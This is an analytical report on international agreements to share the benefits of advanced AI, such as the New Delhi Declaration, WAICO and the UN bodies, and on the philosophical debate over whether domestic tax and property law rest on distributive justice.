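# Distributive justice and international agreements on sharing the benefits of advanced AI

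## What is AI benefit sharing between states?

AI benefit sharing is the deliberate effort to give other countries access to the gains from artificial intelligence by sharing the resources for building AI, access to finished models, or money. Its advocates often have different goals. The UN's AI Advisory Body, an expert panel, argued for it in 2024 as a means to sustainable development. Officials in the Trump administration have stressed the strategic value of getting American AI into emerging markets ahead of rivals. OpenAI's charter lists "broadly distributed benefits" as its first principle. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) groups these calls together under a broad definition, which covers any effort to help other countries gain from AI, or gain from it sooner, whether the gains are economic or social.

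AI benefit sharing is deliberate, so it excludes gains that spread through the market, such as those a nurse in Accra gets from a free chatbot. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) distinguish this passive spread from proactive sharing and use the term only for the latter. They are also wary of the term itself, because "sharing" may mirror dependency and "benefits" can hide how companies extracted the profits.

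*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) defines benefit sharing as the fair distribution of, and access to, AI's opportunities and gains under conditions of safety. The framework combines redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with capacity building, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities, so under it states would share some things and withhold others. Because fairness is part of this definition, an unfair deal does not count as benefit sharing. Dennis and colleagues' definition leaves open whether a deal is fair, which makes it the better starting point for asking that question.

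Advanced AI means general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capabilities, and the stronger systems that may follow them. Narrow systems, by contrast, do one job, such as reading X-rays. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) makes the same distinction and adds that advanced systems may become capable of improving themselves. Wiaterek and Snoeij use the term "transformative AI" for AI that would change society on the scale of another industrial revolution. Part of what states propose to share does not exist yet, and nobody knows how large it will be.

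### Why the gains may be uneven

Compute, the processing power that developers need to train and run AI models, is concentrated in the United States. *Geopolitics of AI*, a page of running estimates from the research group Epoch AI, puts 72 percent of the AI compute installed since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself, which leaves less than a fifth for all other countries. Ownership can differ from location, since an American firm can run a data center abroad, but it is just as lopsided. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Because compute is among the costliest inputs to AI, these shares are also a rough guide to who has invested. Revenue is concentrated too. Even in China, the country in second place, the six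 leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together from AI.

Use of AI has spread further than ownership. Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. The figures in the table below come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) and, for the latest quarter, from a news agency story, Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026). The ratios and the last gap are calculated from those figures.

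| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The divide in AI use that Microsoft describes is widening in percentage points, but the ratio has hardly changed because use grew at nearly the same rate in both places from different starting points. Diplomats who promised to "close the AI gap" would have to specify whether they meant the percentage-point difference or the ratio.

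The figures are estimates that Microsoft builds from its own usage data, adjusted for each country's devices, internet access and population. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that they are less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China. Someone who opened a chatbot once also counts the same as someone who works with one all day.

Microsoft attributes the gap more to a lack of infrastructure and basic skills than to a lack of interest. In the South, 88.9 percent of people have electricity, compared with 98.1 percent in the North. The differences are larger for internet access (65.7 versus 90.1 percent) and basic digital skills (48.2 versus 70.1 percent).

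If everyone in a country used a foreign AI model, they would get cheaper services and better software, but the fees and profits would still go abroad. Dennis and colleagues also worry about jobs. Many low- and middle-income countries compete by doing labor-intensive work cheaply, and AI could take away this advantage by automating that work.

They also take seriously the possibility that benefit sharing is redundant. People in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times, and the price of using a leading model keeps falling. At early 2025 prices, a month of moderate use cost about $18, roughly 9 percent of monthly output per person in India and 17 percent in Ethiopia. If prices keep falling, the case for subsidizing access weakens. The case for sharing money is less affected, because cheaper access doesn't redistribute the profits.

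### What states can share

Dennis and colleagues sort the options by what changes hands.

Resources for developing AI include compute, skilled people, data, and knowledge of how to train a model. States could pool chips and grant time on them to developers in poorer countries, much as states pooled resources for particle physics at CERN. *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), a workshop summary from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes a more modest version in which India's public supercomputers would provide compute credits and host multilingual models for partner countries. But each resource depends on the others. A cluster of chips is of little use to a country whose engineers have left, and in 2022 reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India had stayed there.

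People can access a model through an app, through an interface that lets other software call it, or by downloading the model itself. Developers could widen access by charging less in poorer countries, as Netflix and Amazon's cloud business already do. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month worldwide, which over a year is at least a fifth of average income per person in the countries that the World Bank classes as low-income. But customers in rich countries can disguise their location to pay the lower price, and a developer that loses money has little room for discounts. Free downloads remove the need for regional pricing, though nobody can recall a downloaded model if it proves dangerous.

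Money is the most flexible form of benefit sharing, since the recipient can spend it on AI or anything else. Governments could tax AI profits and raise their foreign aid, or a public body could buy shares in AI companies and pay dividends across borders. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) combines AI development funds, run through the UN, the World Bank and regional banks, with controlled transfers of compute, algorithms and data. The record of foreign aid is discouraging. The UN has long asked rich countries to give 0.7 percent of national income in aid, but in 2023 only five of 31 countries in the OECD, a club of mostly rich states, exceeded that.

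The form of the benefit also affects who gains. Cash can go directly to the poorest people in a country, whereas compute goes first to the country's AI developers and reaches others later, if at all.

A company can promise to share its AI profits without any state being involved. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) propose that AI firms commit in advance to donating part of their profits if those profits reach an extreme level, such as one percent of the world's total output. Committing early costs a firm little. If it sees a one-in-a-thousand chance of owing $100 billion, its expected cost is $100 million, and it may win goodwill from employees and governments in return. The firm signs a contract with a "distributor", the body that receives the money and spends it or passes it on. The clause can therefore bind a firm legally, but it is not a treaty, so no state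 has to contribute, and firms that don't sign owe nothing. OpenAI had a similar arrangement that capped investors' returns and gave the excess to a nonprofit, but by January 2025 the press was reporting that it planned to drop the cap.

### Why a state signs, whether it is bound, and what it owed

Dennis and colleagues find three kinds of motive behind the calls for sharing. The first is inclusive growth, which covers both development in poorer countries and help for workers whose jobs AI takes over. The second is technological self-determination, a nation's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own values and needs. The third is geopolitical. A leading state may want others to adopt its safety standards, stay out of a dangerous race, help guard against cyberattacks and pandemics, or become allies and customers. *Sharing the AI Windfall* argues that the United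 States should use benefits to induce other states to join a coalition on safe AI.

These motives can conflict within a single deal. For example, a government that joins for the sake of self-determination may come to rely on compute that a foreign power can switch off. It then loses some self-determination, while the foreign power gains influence, which may be why it agreed to the deal.

A state's motives, however mixed, explain only why it signs. Whether the term then binds the state in law is a separate question, about its legal force. Whether the benefit was owed before anyone signed is a third question, about the term's ground, meaning what makes it owed or legitimate.

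Suppose a thief returns a stolen bicycle under a settlement, only to keep the police away. The motive is fear, the settlement has legal force, and the ground for returning the bicycle is that it belonged to its owner all along, so the thief could not fairly have asked for payment.

The same distinction applies to AI. Suppose one state gives another state's universities time on its chips, and in exchange the second state enforces the first state's export controls. If the second state had no prior claim to the compute, this is a trade, and a fair agreement can be enough to make it legitimate. If the second state did have a claim, the first has demanded something in return for what it already owed.

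A benefit-sharing commitment can also be legally binding but require very little. Article VII of a proposed treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would require each party to "collaborate in good-faith" toward effective measures for distributing AI's benefits globally. A government could fully comply by negotiating sincerely, even if it transferred nothing.

Wiaterek and Snoeij observe that equitable distribution, though praiseworthy as a matter of global justice, barely influences decisions. They may well be right, but this is a finding about motives, not obligations. People who pay tax only to avoid a penalty still owe it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative comes closer to a basis for an obligation when it mentions the internationally recognized right to share in the benefits of scientific progress. If that right covers AI, people had some claim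 to its benefits before any state signed an AI agreement, and the agreement would only spell out that claim.

### The vocabulary of justice

Distributive justice is the set of principles for who is owed what share of benefits and burdens. Dennis and colleagues list unsettled questions that fall under it, such as whether every state should get an equal share or whether shares should depend on population. If a $100 billion fund were split equally among the UN's 193 members, India and Tuvalu would each get about $0.5 billion. If it were split per person, India would get nearly $18 billion and Tuvalu a little over $100,000.

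A duty of justice is a duty to give others what they have a claim to. Someone who fails to do this wrongs them, and they are entitled to complain.

A humanitarian duty is a duty to relieve severe need. It is owed to anyone, anywhere, and ends when the need is met. It would cover the nearly 700 million people who live in extreme poverty, but not a middle-income country that is merely falling behind in AI.

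The political conception of justice is the view that full distributive justice applies only among people who share a state or a similar authority. Its best-known defenders, Thomas Nagel and John Rawls, hold different versions of it. Defenders can still accept humanitarian duties toward foreigners.

On the cosmopolitan view, distributive justice applies among all people, whichever state they belong to. Individuals hold the claims of justice, and governments and treaties are means of meeting them.

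The terms of an agreement to share AI's benefits might express duties of distributive justice that hold across borders, just as some philosophers think tax and property law express such duties within a state. Or the terms might only reflect bargaining between states, in which case they would depend on what each side could get without an agreement.

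## What have states agreed about sharing AI's benefits?

Since August 2025, states and UN officials have created four arrangements that deal with sharing AI's benefits and proposed a fifth. Only one of them, the agreement founding a new China-led organization, is a treaty.

| Instrument | Who takes part | Legal force | Reason given for sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 89 countries, the EU and a UN farm fund | None | Welfare of all; development |
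| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | 38 founding members, none from the G7 or the EU | Treaty, for states that ratify it | Narrowing the gap between rich and poor countries |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, 2025 | 40 experts on the panel; the dialogue is open to every government | No duty to share anything | Common evidence; a voice for every country |
| UN capacity-building network | More than 20 countries have nominated centers | Voluntary | Helping developing countries build their own systems |
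| Global Fund for AI | Nobody yet (a proposal as of July 2026) | None | Unequal access to compute, skills and investment |

### The New Delhi Declaration

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on February 18 and 19, 2026. When the summit closed, 86 countries, including the United States and China, and two international organizations had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact, according to The National, an Emirati newspaper. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, according to Construction World's *More Countries Join New Delhi Declaration On AI Impact*. This brought the total to 91: 89 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development.

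The text adopted at the AI Impact Summit (2026) opens with the motto "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". The signatories then say they believe that AI's promise "is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity". A government could accept this as a reason to share the benefits and still deny that anyone has a claim to a share.

The part on AI resources has a second motto, "the world is one family", and calls for more affordable access so that all countries can use AI "for the benefit of their citizens". Although the motto covers everyone, this wording leaves each government to look after its own people. The signatories then "take note of" a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which they describe as "a voluntary and non-binding framework". In diplomatic usage, taking note of a document means acknowledging it without endorsing it.

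Each of the declaration's seven themes, from science to energy efficiency, includes at least one initiative that the signatories label voluntary. No clause specifies a sum of money, a deadline or a country that has to give something up. In the preamble, the signatories also promise to respect national sovereignty, which protects both a poor country's freedom to choose its own AI policy and a rich country's freedom to keep its compute.

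The words "fair" and "equitable" do not occur in the declaration, but the Indian government told reporters that the declaration stressed the need for benefits to be "equitably shared". Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, an entry on an Indian public information portal, repeats the phrase. The government may have been summarizing loosely, but the two wordings differ in substance, because benefits could be "shared" if poor countries got only a tiny part of them, but they probably would not be "equitably shared".

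### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed this body, known as WAICO, in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* counted ten African and twelve Asian countries, as well as others such as Russia, Brazil and Serbia. RIA Novosti's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* (2026) lists all 29, of which 17 had also endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more signed at the end of July, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania. By mid-August, China's foreign minister was putting the number of founding states at 38.

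Signing a treaty of this kind does not normally bind a state until the state also ratifies or accepts it. China became the first of the 38 signatories to do so in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Russia accepted the agreement by a government decree that took effect on November 26, according to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, which gives the same date for the agreement itself. Many other signatories were still in the process of ratifying it that autumn.

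*Интеллектуальное большинство* ("The Intellectual Majority"), by the Russian foreign policy expert Anna Sytnik, gives the fullest account of the terms, based on the text that Russia's foreign ministry published. Any state may join. Each member has one vote in the council, which decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. The organization deals only with civilian AI. Members settle disputes by consultation, and none of them can force another into arbitration. Money comes from annual contributions and, if the council approves, from voluntary gifts by states, companies and individuals. The agreement sets no limit on how much of the budget one donor may supply.

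So the treaty will bind its members mainly on how the organization is run. Neither Sytnik nor the news reports mention a clause that obliges one member to transfer chips, models or money to another. Only China has made offers of that kind, promising developing countries 5,000 training places, centers for applying AI, and a weather-warning system called MAZU for 30 countries. Even if all the training places went to the other 37 founders, each would get about 135.

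The agreement's stated aims go further than its reported duties. According to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026), they include steering AI in a "beneficial, safe and equitable direction" and bringing benefits to all humanity. The guiding principle is "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits". The aims and the principle suggest different reasons for sharing. If benefits are a return on cooperation, a country outside the organization has no grounds for complaint, but if they are for all humanity, contribution should not matter. Summaries of the agreement do not explain how the two relate.

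The members also have their own reasons for joining. Tehran Times' *Iran becomes a founding member of WAICO* emphasizes that the agreement sets no conditions on a member's political system and aims to narrow the gap in access between richer and poorer countries. In a statement carried in Rambler's *Россия присоединилась к созданию новой мировой организации по искусственному интеллекту*, Russia's foreign ministry wants "fair mechanisms" through which states can develop their own technology, so it treats fairness largely as a matter of sovereignty.

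At the organization's first meeting, held in Beijing in November 2026, an Iranian official asked for "fair, non-discriminatory, and affordable access" to AI models and computing power for all countries, as Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports. This was something like a claim to fair treatment. Another Iranian official described an exchange, noting that China had strong technology while Iran had specialized workers and places to apply it. The request for access suggests that membership had not already secured it.

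### The UN panel, dialogue, network and fund

The UN's bodies are open to many more countries but so far have less to distribute. In August 2025, member states adopted General Assembly resolution 79/325, which set the terms for an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The resolution does not require any country to share AI.

The panel has 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 applicants, and its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. It released its first findings in mid-2026. The summary of the UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls AI's potential benefits enormous and links them to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for reducing poverty, disease and other problems. The panel says these benefits depend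 on people introducing and using AI thoughtfully. The dialogue met for the first time in Geneva on July 6 and 7, about a week after the report came out.

Eleven days after the Geneva meeting opened, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a conference in Shanghai that the next step was to turn such commitments into practical support, according to a UN news report reprinted by Global Issues (*Guterres*, 2026). More than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centers for a Global Network for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building, which is to help countries train people and share expertise. Guterres said he would soon present recommendations for a Global Fund for AI, and asked governments to support both the network and the fund.

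The fund was therefore still a proposal in July 2026. Its recommendations had not been published, and the UN's report of the speech mentions no pledge of money. Of all these projects, the fund could most directly move resources from rich countries to poor ones, but it is also the furthest from being set up.

In Shanghai, Guterres argued for help with money and skills by appealing to consequences: a third of humanity is offline, compute is concentrated in a few places, and without help AI could deepen inequality. His argument about decision-making was closer to a claim about rights. He said technology that will shape humanity's future "must be shaped by all humanity" and that every nation needs a seat at the table. The idea is that people have a right to a say in what affects them, and a country could have that right even if AI made it richer. The UN has gone some way toward giving countries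 a say in the rules, though this is different from giving them a share of the gains.

### What the United States and China want from sharing

Chinese officials present AI as something everyone should be able to use. Xi Jinping said that founding WAICO answered "the call of the Global South", and Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) describes the body as a step toward making AI "an international public good". In economics, a public good is something people can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to stop anyone from using. A model that people can download freely comes close to this definition, but the chips that run it do not, because computing time taken by one user is unavailable to others.

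At the UN meetings in Geneva, Chinese officials and executives urged ministers from Pakistan, Zambia and other countries to build on free Chinese models. Semafor's *Token diplomacy* compares this with the ports and railways that China financed abroad over the previous decade. It also argues that China stands to gain, because cheap exports of solar panels and electric cars helped Chinese firms set standards that others followed, and free models could do the same.

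Donald Trump's public position is that the nation that leads in AI "wins", as the Associated Press reported in *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). His administration endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, but its officials were absent from Geneva, and it has formed its own groupings instead. Pax Silica, which covers the AI supply chain from minerals to chips, began in December 2025 with seven signatories and had 24 by the following summer. A separate AI Opportunity Statement on spreading AI infrastructure and use had 35 signatories by August, according to AI Central's *Tug-of-War*. Rivalry can still widen access. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the United States needs more open models of its own to counter China's.

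Other countries have to choose between these offers or try to accept both. Kazakhstan joined both Pax Silica, the American coalition, and WAICO, the Chinese one. The United States then drafted a warning that Pax Silica members who also join WAICO could lose their place, though Sytnik notes that this was still a draft. If the United States adopted it, access to one country's technology would depend on refusing another's. The benefit would become part of a bargain, and a country with few alternatives would have little power to object to the terms.

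### Does global justice influence what states agree?

In April 2025, before states had adopted any of these arrangements, Wiaterek and Snoeij argued that global justice barely influences decisions, for structural reasons. Governments guard AI as a national security asset because the same system can have civilian and military uses. Private firms lead its development and expect little profit from poorer markets. Countries have no common norms on access or intellectual property, and many intended recipients lack the schools, infrastructure and settled regulation to use what they might get.

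They argue that rivalry between the United States and China makes matters worse because sharing AI, like giving foreign aid, becomes a way to win influence. They add that a country that dislikes one aid donor's conditions can often go to another, but few middle powers can supply advanced AI, so recipients end up choosing between the United States and China.

Much of what has happened since fits this account. Eighty-nine countries endorsed language on sharing that required nothing of them, but the rich democracies did not join an organization that had a treaty and a budget. Wiaterek and Snoeij had hoped that India, the largest open market for the big technology firms, might use that position to win better terms for poorer countries. Ten months later, India did get the United States and China to endorse the same text, but its terms on access were voluntary.

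The record isn't enough to establish governments' motives, though. Wiaterek and Snoeij's short commentary relies more on the disappointing results of earlier sharing schemes in health and outer space than on evidence of how negotiators make decisions. Sincere governments can also agree to weak terms. A minister who believed that AI's benefits were owed to poorer countries might still sign a voluntary declaration because it was the most that everyone would accept.

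A state giving up something valuable to a country with nothing to offer back would be stronger evidence of generosity. Some recipients of China's weather-warning system are poor and need it badly, but they can still offer China something in return. Sytnik regards WAICO as a continuation of Beijing's long effort to spread its own technical standards, and a country can help China by adopting those standards or voting with it in the council. The gift is therefore consistent with both generosity and self-interest.

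Supporters of the new bodies mostly reply by pointing to what the bodies can do. On participation, Inegbedion argues in *The fever in Geneva*, a column for a Nigerian newspaper, that the panel gives governments with very different priorities shared evidence to start from, so they need not negotiate on political interest alone. If he is right, a poor country's delegation arrives better informed than it could afford to be by itself, which may improve the terms it gets even if the other governments don't care about justice.

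Another argument is practical. Sam Daws, an adviser to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that Chinese technology could lower costs for developing countries and that WAICO could help them build capacity. He wants outside help to follow each government's own priorities, and Chinese institutions to train diplomats from small UN missions to take part in writing the rules. Sytnik suggests that a second organization might be useful because the UN brings 193 states together to agree on principles but doesn't distribute chips, cloud computing or rights to models.

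Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, comes closest to answering this question in terms of justice. He said that WAICO would help build a "fair and reasonable" system of global AI governance, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. But he was describing the system that China hopes to build, and he did not say how another country could judge whether it had been treated fairly.

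Sytnik argues that the developing countries' majority will matter where members share resources, influence over standards and rights to the results of joint work. WAICO gives its members equal votes, but its headquarters is in Shanghai, its agreement doesn't require the chair to rotate among regions in a fixed order, and it has no standing body of independent experts to check technical proposals to the council. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* warns the West against dismissing the organization as theater, since it can shape how the world uses AI without formal authority. If so, the people who draft its standards will have more influence than the members who vote on them.

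## How do domestic tax and property law rest on justice?

So far, governments have promised to share AI's benefits without accepting that anyone is entitled to a share. People usually see sharing within a country differently. A resident who never agreed to a tax must still pay it, and many people think she owes her fellow citizens her part of the cost of schools and pensions. If tax and property law do rest on justice, they offer a model for testing agreements between states. The best-known recent account of that model starts from the claim that tax does not take anything that already belongs to the taxpayer.

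### Does tax take what people already own?

When President George W. Bush promoted tax cuts, he told Americans that their incomes belonged to them and not to the government. Johnston (2002), in *Taxes and Justice*, describes this as the kind of rhetoric that Murphy and Nagel (2002) set out to refute in *The Myth of Ownership*. Murphy and Nagel call the belief behind it "everyday libertarianism", the view that people own what they earn in the market and the state must justify taking any of it. They reject this view in four steps.

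1. Property is a legal convention. Someone owns a house or a patent because her community has rules about who may use it, sell it and inherit it, and because courts enforce those rules.
2. Tax is part of those rules. A sales tax helps to determine what a seller gets from a sale, and taxes pay for the courts, registries and police that a modern market needs.
3. Pretax income therefore has no moral standing of its own. *The Myth of Pretax Income*, a notice in the Michigan Law Review, puts the reasoning briefly: without taxes there would be no government, without government there would be anarchy, and in anarchy nobody would have any income. The figure at the top of a payslip is only a step in working out what a person owns, which is what a legitimate system leaves her after tax.
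4. A tax is just or unjust only as part of the whole system. The test is whether the laws on property, contract and tax together produce a just result, which Murphy and Nagel shorten to "Outcomes, not Burdens".

Tax rates alone can mislead about how generous a legal system is to someone, because property law also affects what people earn. Suppose an inventor earns $100,000 a year in royalties under a law that grants long patents, and pays $30,000 in tax. Under laws that grant shorter patents, she earns $75,000 and pays $5,000. Her tax rate is 30 percent in the first system and under 7 percent in the second, but she keeps $70,000 in both. The public gains through tax revenue in the first system and through cheaper copies of her invention in the second.

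This argument differs from the weaker one that the state may collect a share of everyone's money because it helped to make it. Verbeek (2024), in *Isolationism, instrumentalism and fiscal policy*, explains why the weaker argument fails. A farmer gets no harvest without fertile soil, but it doesn't follow that the whole harvest is due to the soil, because the farmer's work was necessary too. Verbeek finds two better arguments in the book. One is that everyday libertarians are shortsighted, because they accept the state's market rules as given and treat only its taxes as interference. The other, the argument from convention, is that if a community's rules settle who owns what, nobody can appeal to ownership to judge those rules.

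Murphy and Nagel conclude that older ideas of fair taxation start in the wrong place. One is the benefit principle, under which people pay in proportion to what they gain from the state. *The moral force of the benefit principle* (Voyiakis 2025) opens with their verdict that this principle conflicts with every significant theory of social and economic justice. For example, a poor family on income support would have to pay for its own support. Each person's gain is also hard to measure. *Morals and Markets* (Maultzsch 2004) explains that Murphy and Nagel follow Thomas Hobbes in thinking that without a government everyone would be very badly off, and about equally so. Nearly everything anyone has would then count as a benefit from the state.

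Someone could accept all four steps and still favor low taxes, if she thought they led to the most just results. Murphy and Nagel remove an objection to redistribution, but whether redistribution is a duty depends on the theory of justice one applies to the system. It also does not immediately follow that a country's national income lacks independent standing in the same way, because no world legislature writes the rules behind it.

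### Why a free contract can still be unfair

Philosophers who ask whether domestic tax and property law are just most often apply John Rawls's theory of justice. Rawls calls a society's main institutions, considered as one system, its basic structure. His 1978 essay *The Basic Structure as Subject* lists the constitution, the legally recognized forms of property, the family and the organization of the economy as parts of it. Together these institutions assign people their rights and duties and shape how they divide the gains from cooperation.

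Rawls's principles apply to the basic structure of society and only indirectly to the groups inside it. In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls (2001) gives the example of churches, which may excommunicate heretics but may not burn them, because the basic structure protects liberty of conscience. Similarly, parents need not divide the family's wealth by the difference principle, Rawls's rule that inequalities must work to the greatest benefit of the worst-off group.

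One reason to start with the structure is that fair deals can add up to an unfair situation. Imagine a village where a hundred families own equal plots of land. After a bad harvest, a few families sell at a fair price. The buyers prosper, buy more, and leave their land to their children, until five families own nearly all the land even though nobody has cheated or threatened anyone.

A man without land now asks one of the five families for a job. His work is worth $30 an hour to them, and his only alternative is to gather firewood for $5 an hour. Any wage between those figures leaves both sides better off than no deal, so he might freely accept $8. If he still had a plot that earned him $20 an hour, he would refuse any wage below that. The distribution of land thus changes the wages he would accept, even though his work is worth the same.

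A court applying only contract law would find nothing wrong with the $8 wage, because it would look only for force or fraud in that agreement. The unfairness came from many sales over several generations, none of which was unfair on its own. Rawls argues that a society therefore needs a second kind of rule to maintain what he calls background justice, the fair conditions under which people make agreements. His examples include inheritance laws that stop wealth from piling up in a few hands, and fair access to education. He compares the arrangements that the difference principle requires to the draft in professional sports, which usually gives the weakest teams first choice of new players. The draft keeps later games worth playing, while the teams still play each game to win.

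Rawls's other reason is that the basic structure affects people deeply from birth. Their prospects depend on the class they come from, their natural talents and their luck, and institutions determine how much each of these matters. Institutions also influence what people want, since someone who expects few opportunities will probably form modest ambitions.

Rawls concludes that nobody should get a larger share merely because they have a "threat advantage". To find principles that don't depend on such an advantage, he imagines people choosing the rules for their society without knowing their own class, race, sex or talents. A person who doesn't know whether she is rich has no reason to insist on rules that favor the rich. In *A Theory of Justice*, he writes that the principles chosen this way "are to regulate all further agreements".

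### Terms that are both bargained and just

In a society with just background rules, a bargained wage can rest on justice even if the worker and the employer each want as much as possible and never think about fairness. Rawls holds that if the rules are just and everyone follows them, the resulting distribution is acceptable, whatever it turns out to be. The wage's legitimacy depends on both the rules and the agreement, but not on the two sides' motives.

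So an agreement on AI can result from bargaining and still be just. A government that drives a hard bargain over access to compute may end up with terms that justice supports. But a poor country's consent to a deal doesn't make the deal fair, just as the landless man's consent didn't make his wage fair. To judge whether a deal is fair, one has to look at the conditions under which the governments bargained and at whether anyone is responsible for keeping those conditions fair.

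Rawls designed the argument for a more or less self-sufficient society and did not extend it to relations between states, which he thought required separate treatment. Thomas Porter, in *The Limits of Background Justice* (2014), contends that Rawls's argument cannot settle how far distributive justice extends. It gives people who owe each other fair terms a reason to regulate background conditions, but it does not establish who those people are. Nagel's view that full duties of distributive justice hold only within a state therefore needs a separate defense, and so does the cosmopolitan view that they extend further.

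### What if people own things before there is any law?

Robert Nozick, Rawls's best-known libertarian critic, rejected the idea that property begins with law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he thought that a state should be judged mainly by whether it respects individual rights, and that only a minimal state, which protects only life, liberty, property and contract, could do so. He held that people can justly acquire things without a state and then give or sell them to others, and that whatever distribution results is just.

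Nozick wrote that taxing earnings from labor is "on a par with forced labor". If the state takes 30 percent of the pay for a 40-hour week, the worker has in effect worked 12 hours for purposes she did not choose. He also objected that such taxes conflict with a person's ownership of herself, as *Taxation, Forced Labor, and Theft* explains.

Murphy and Nagel reply that consistent libertarianism has "deeply implausible results" that hardly anyone accepts (quoted in Reason's *Property Wrongs*, 2003). Their point has some force. *Taxation, Forced Labor, and Theft* concludes that Nozick's arguments, if they succeed, rule out taxes for the arts and scientific research and may rule out taxation altogether. But Nozick wanted to keep a state with police and courts, which have to be funded.

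Implausible results do not refute a theory, however. John Locke held that people can acquire property through labor before there is any law. The Mises Review, a libertarian journal, objects that his followers have a rival theory and are not simply confused. Verbeek, who is not a libertarian, makes a similar criticism and finds no explicit argument in the book that property is conventional. Murphy and Nagel establish at most that people should judge tax and property together, and a Lockean can do that by applying a natural standard of ownership to both. The objection answers the charge of confusion but leaves open whether the natural standard is correct.

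Even if the view that property comes before law is correct, it may not protect what people own today. Nozick's theory requires property to have a just history, and the history of most property includes conquest and theft. Porter notes that Nozick himself suggested the difference principle as a possible rule of thumb for correcting past injustices. Natural ownership may also be less than full. Vallentyne (2012), in *Taxation, Redistribution and Property Rights*, finds that full moral ownership of a resource rules out just taxes on owning or using it, but that several forms of nearly full ownership do not. A person could therefore believe that property comes before law and that some taxes are just.

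Maultzsch has the opposite worry, that if property is only a convention, citizens have no moral rights to use against a state that pursues good outcomes at their expense. But conventions can create real duties. Verbeek's example is that Americans drive on the right only by convention, yet driving on the left there is not morally neutral. Communities also have reasons to have property, such as letting people plan their lives without depending on others. Murphy and Nagel judge a tax system by its results, so a system that made such planning impossible would be unjust by their test. Justice would therefore limit the state even if citizens had no prior right to their property.

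### Can people own their pretax income and still owe tax?

The legal philosopher J. E. Penner thinks both sides put too much weight on property. *Misled by 'Property'* (Penner 2005) argues that tax is not a form of expropriation. In expropriation the state demands a particular thing, such as a field where it wants to build a road, whereas in taxation it demands a certain value, and it usually doesn't matter which assets the taxpayer uses to raise it.

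The philosopher Leif Wenar objected to Penner that the two demands could be morally the same. He argued that a robber who tells Joe to hand over a gold bar worth £50,000 does the same wrong as one who tells him to hand over £50,000. Penner replied that tax and expropriation both involve coercion but raise different questions of justice. Wenar's example does show that whoever demands the money needs a right to it, however they describe the demand.

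Penner compares Murphy and Nagel's argument to using a nuclear weapon to remove one feature of a landscape. He also doubts that governments deserve all the credit for the social conditions that markets need. He thinks they could simply have said that property is one value among several, and that it helps people meet their obligations to others, including any they owe to the state. Jeremy Waldron, another legal philosopher, told him that Murphy and Nagel meant only to challenge the presumption in favor of property, and Penner answered that there was an easier way to do so.

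Verbeek, drawing on the philosopher Govert den Hartogh, describes how ownership and obligation can go together. A homeowner with a mortgage owns the house, even though she has to pay the bank every month and can lose the house if she doesn't. In the same way, a worker could own her whole pretax income and still owe part of it in tax.

If Penner and Verbeek are right, people could still have a duty to pay tax even if Murphy and Nagel were wrong about property. The duty would then rest on what people owe one another. For sharing across borders, one would have to ask both who wrote the rules of ownership and whether people in rich countries owe anything to people in poor ones apart from those rules.

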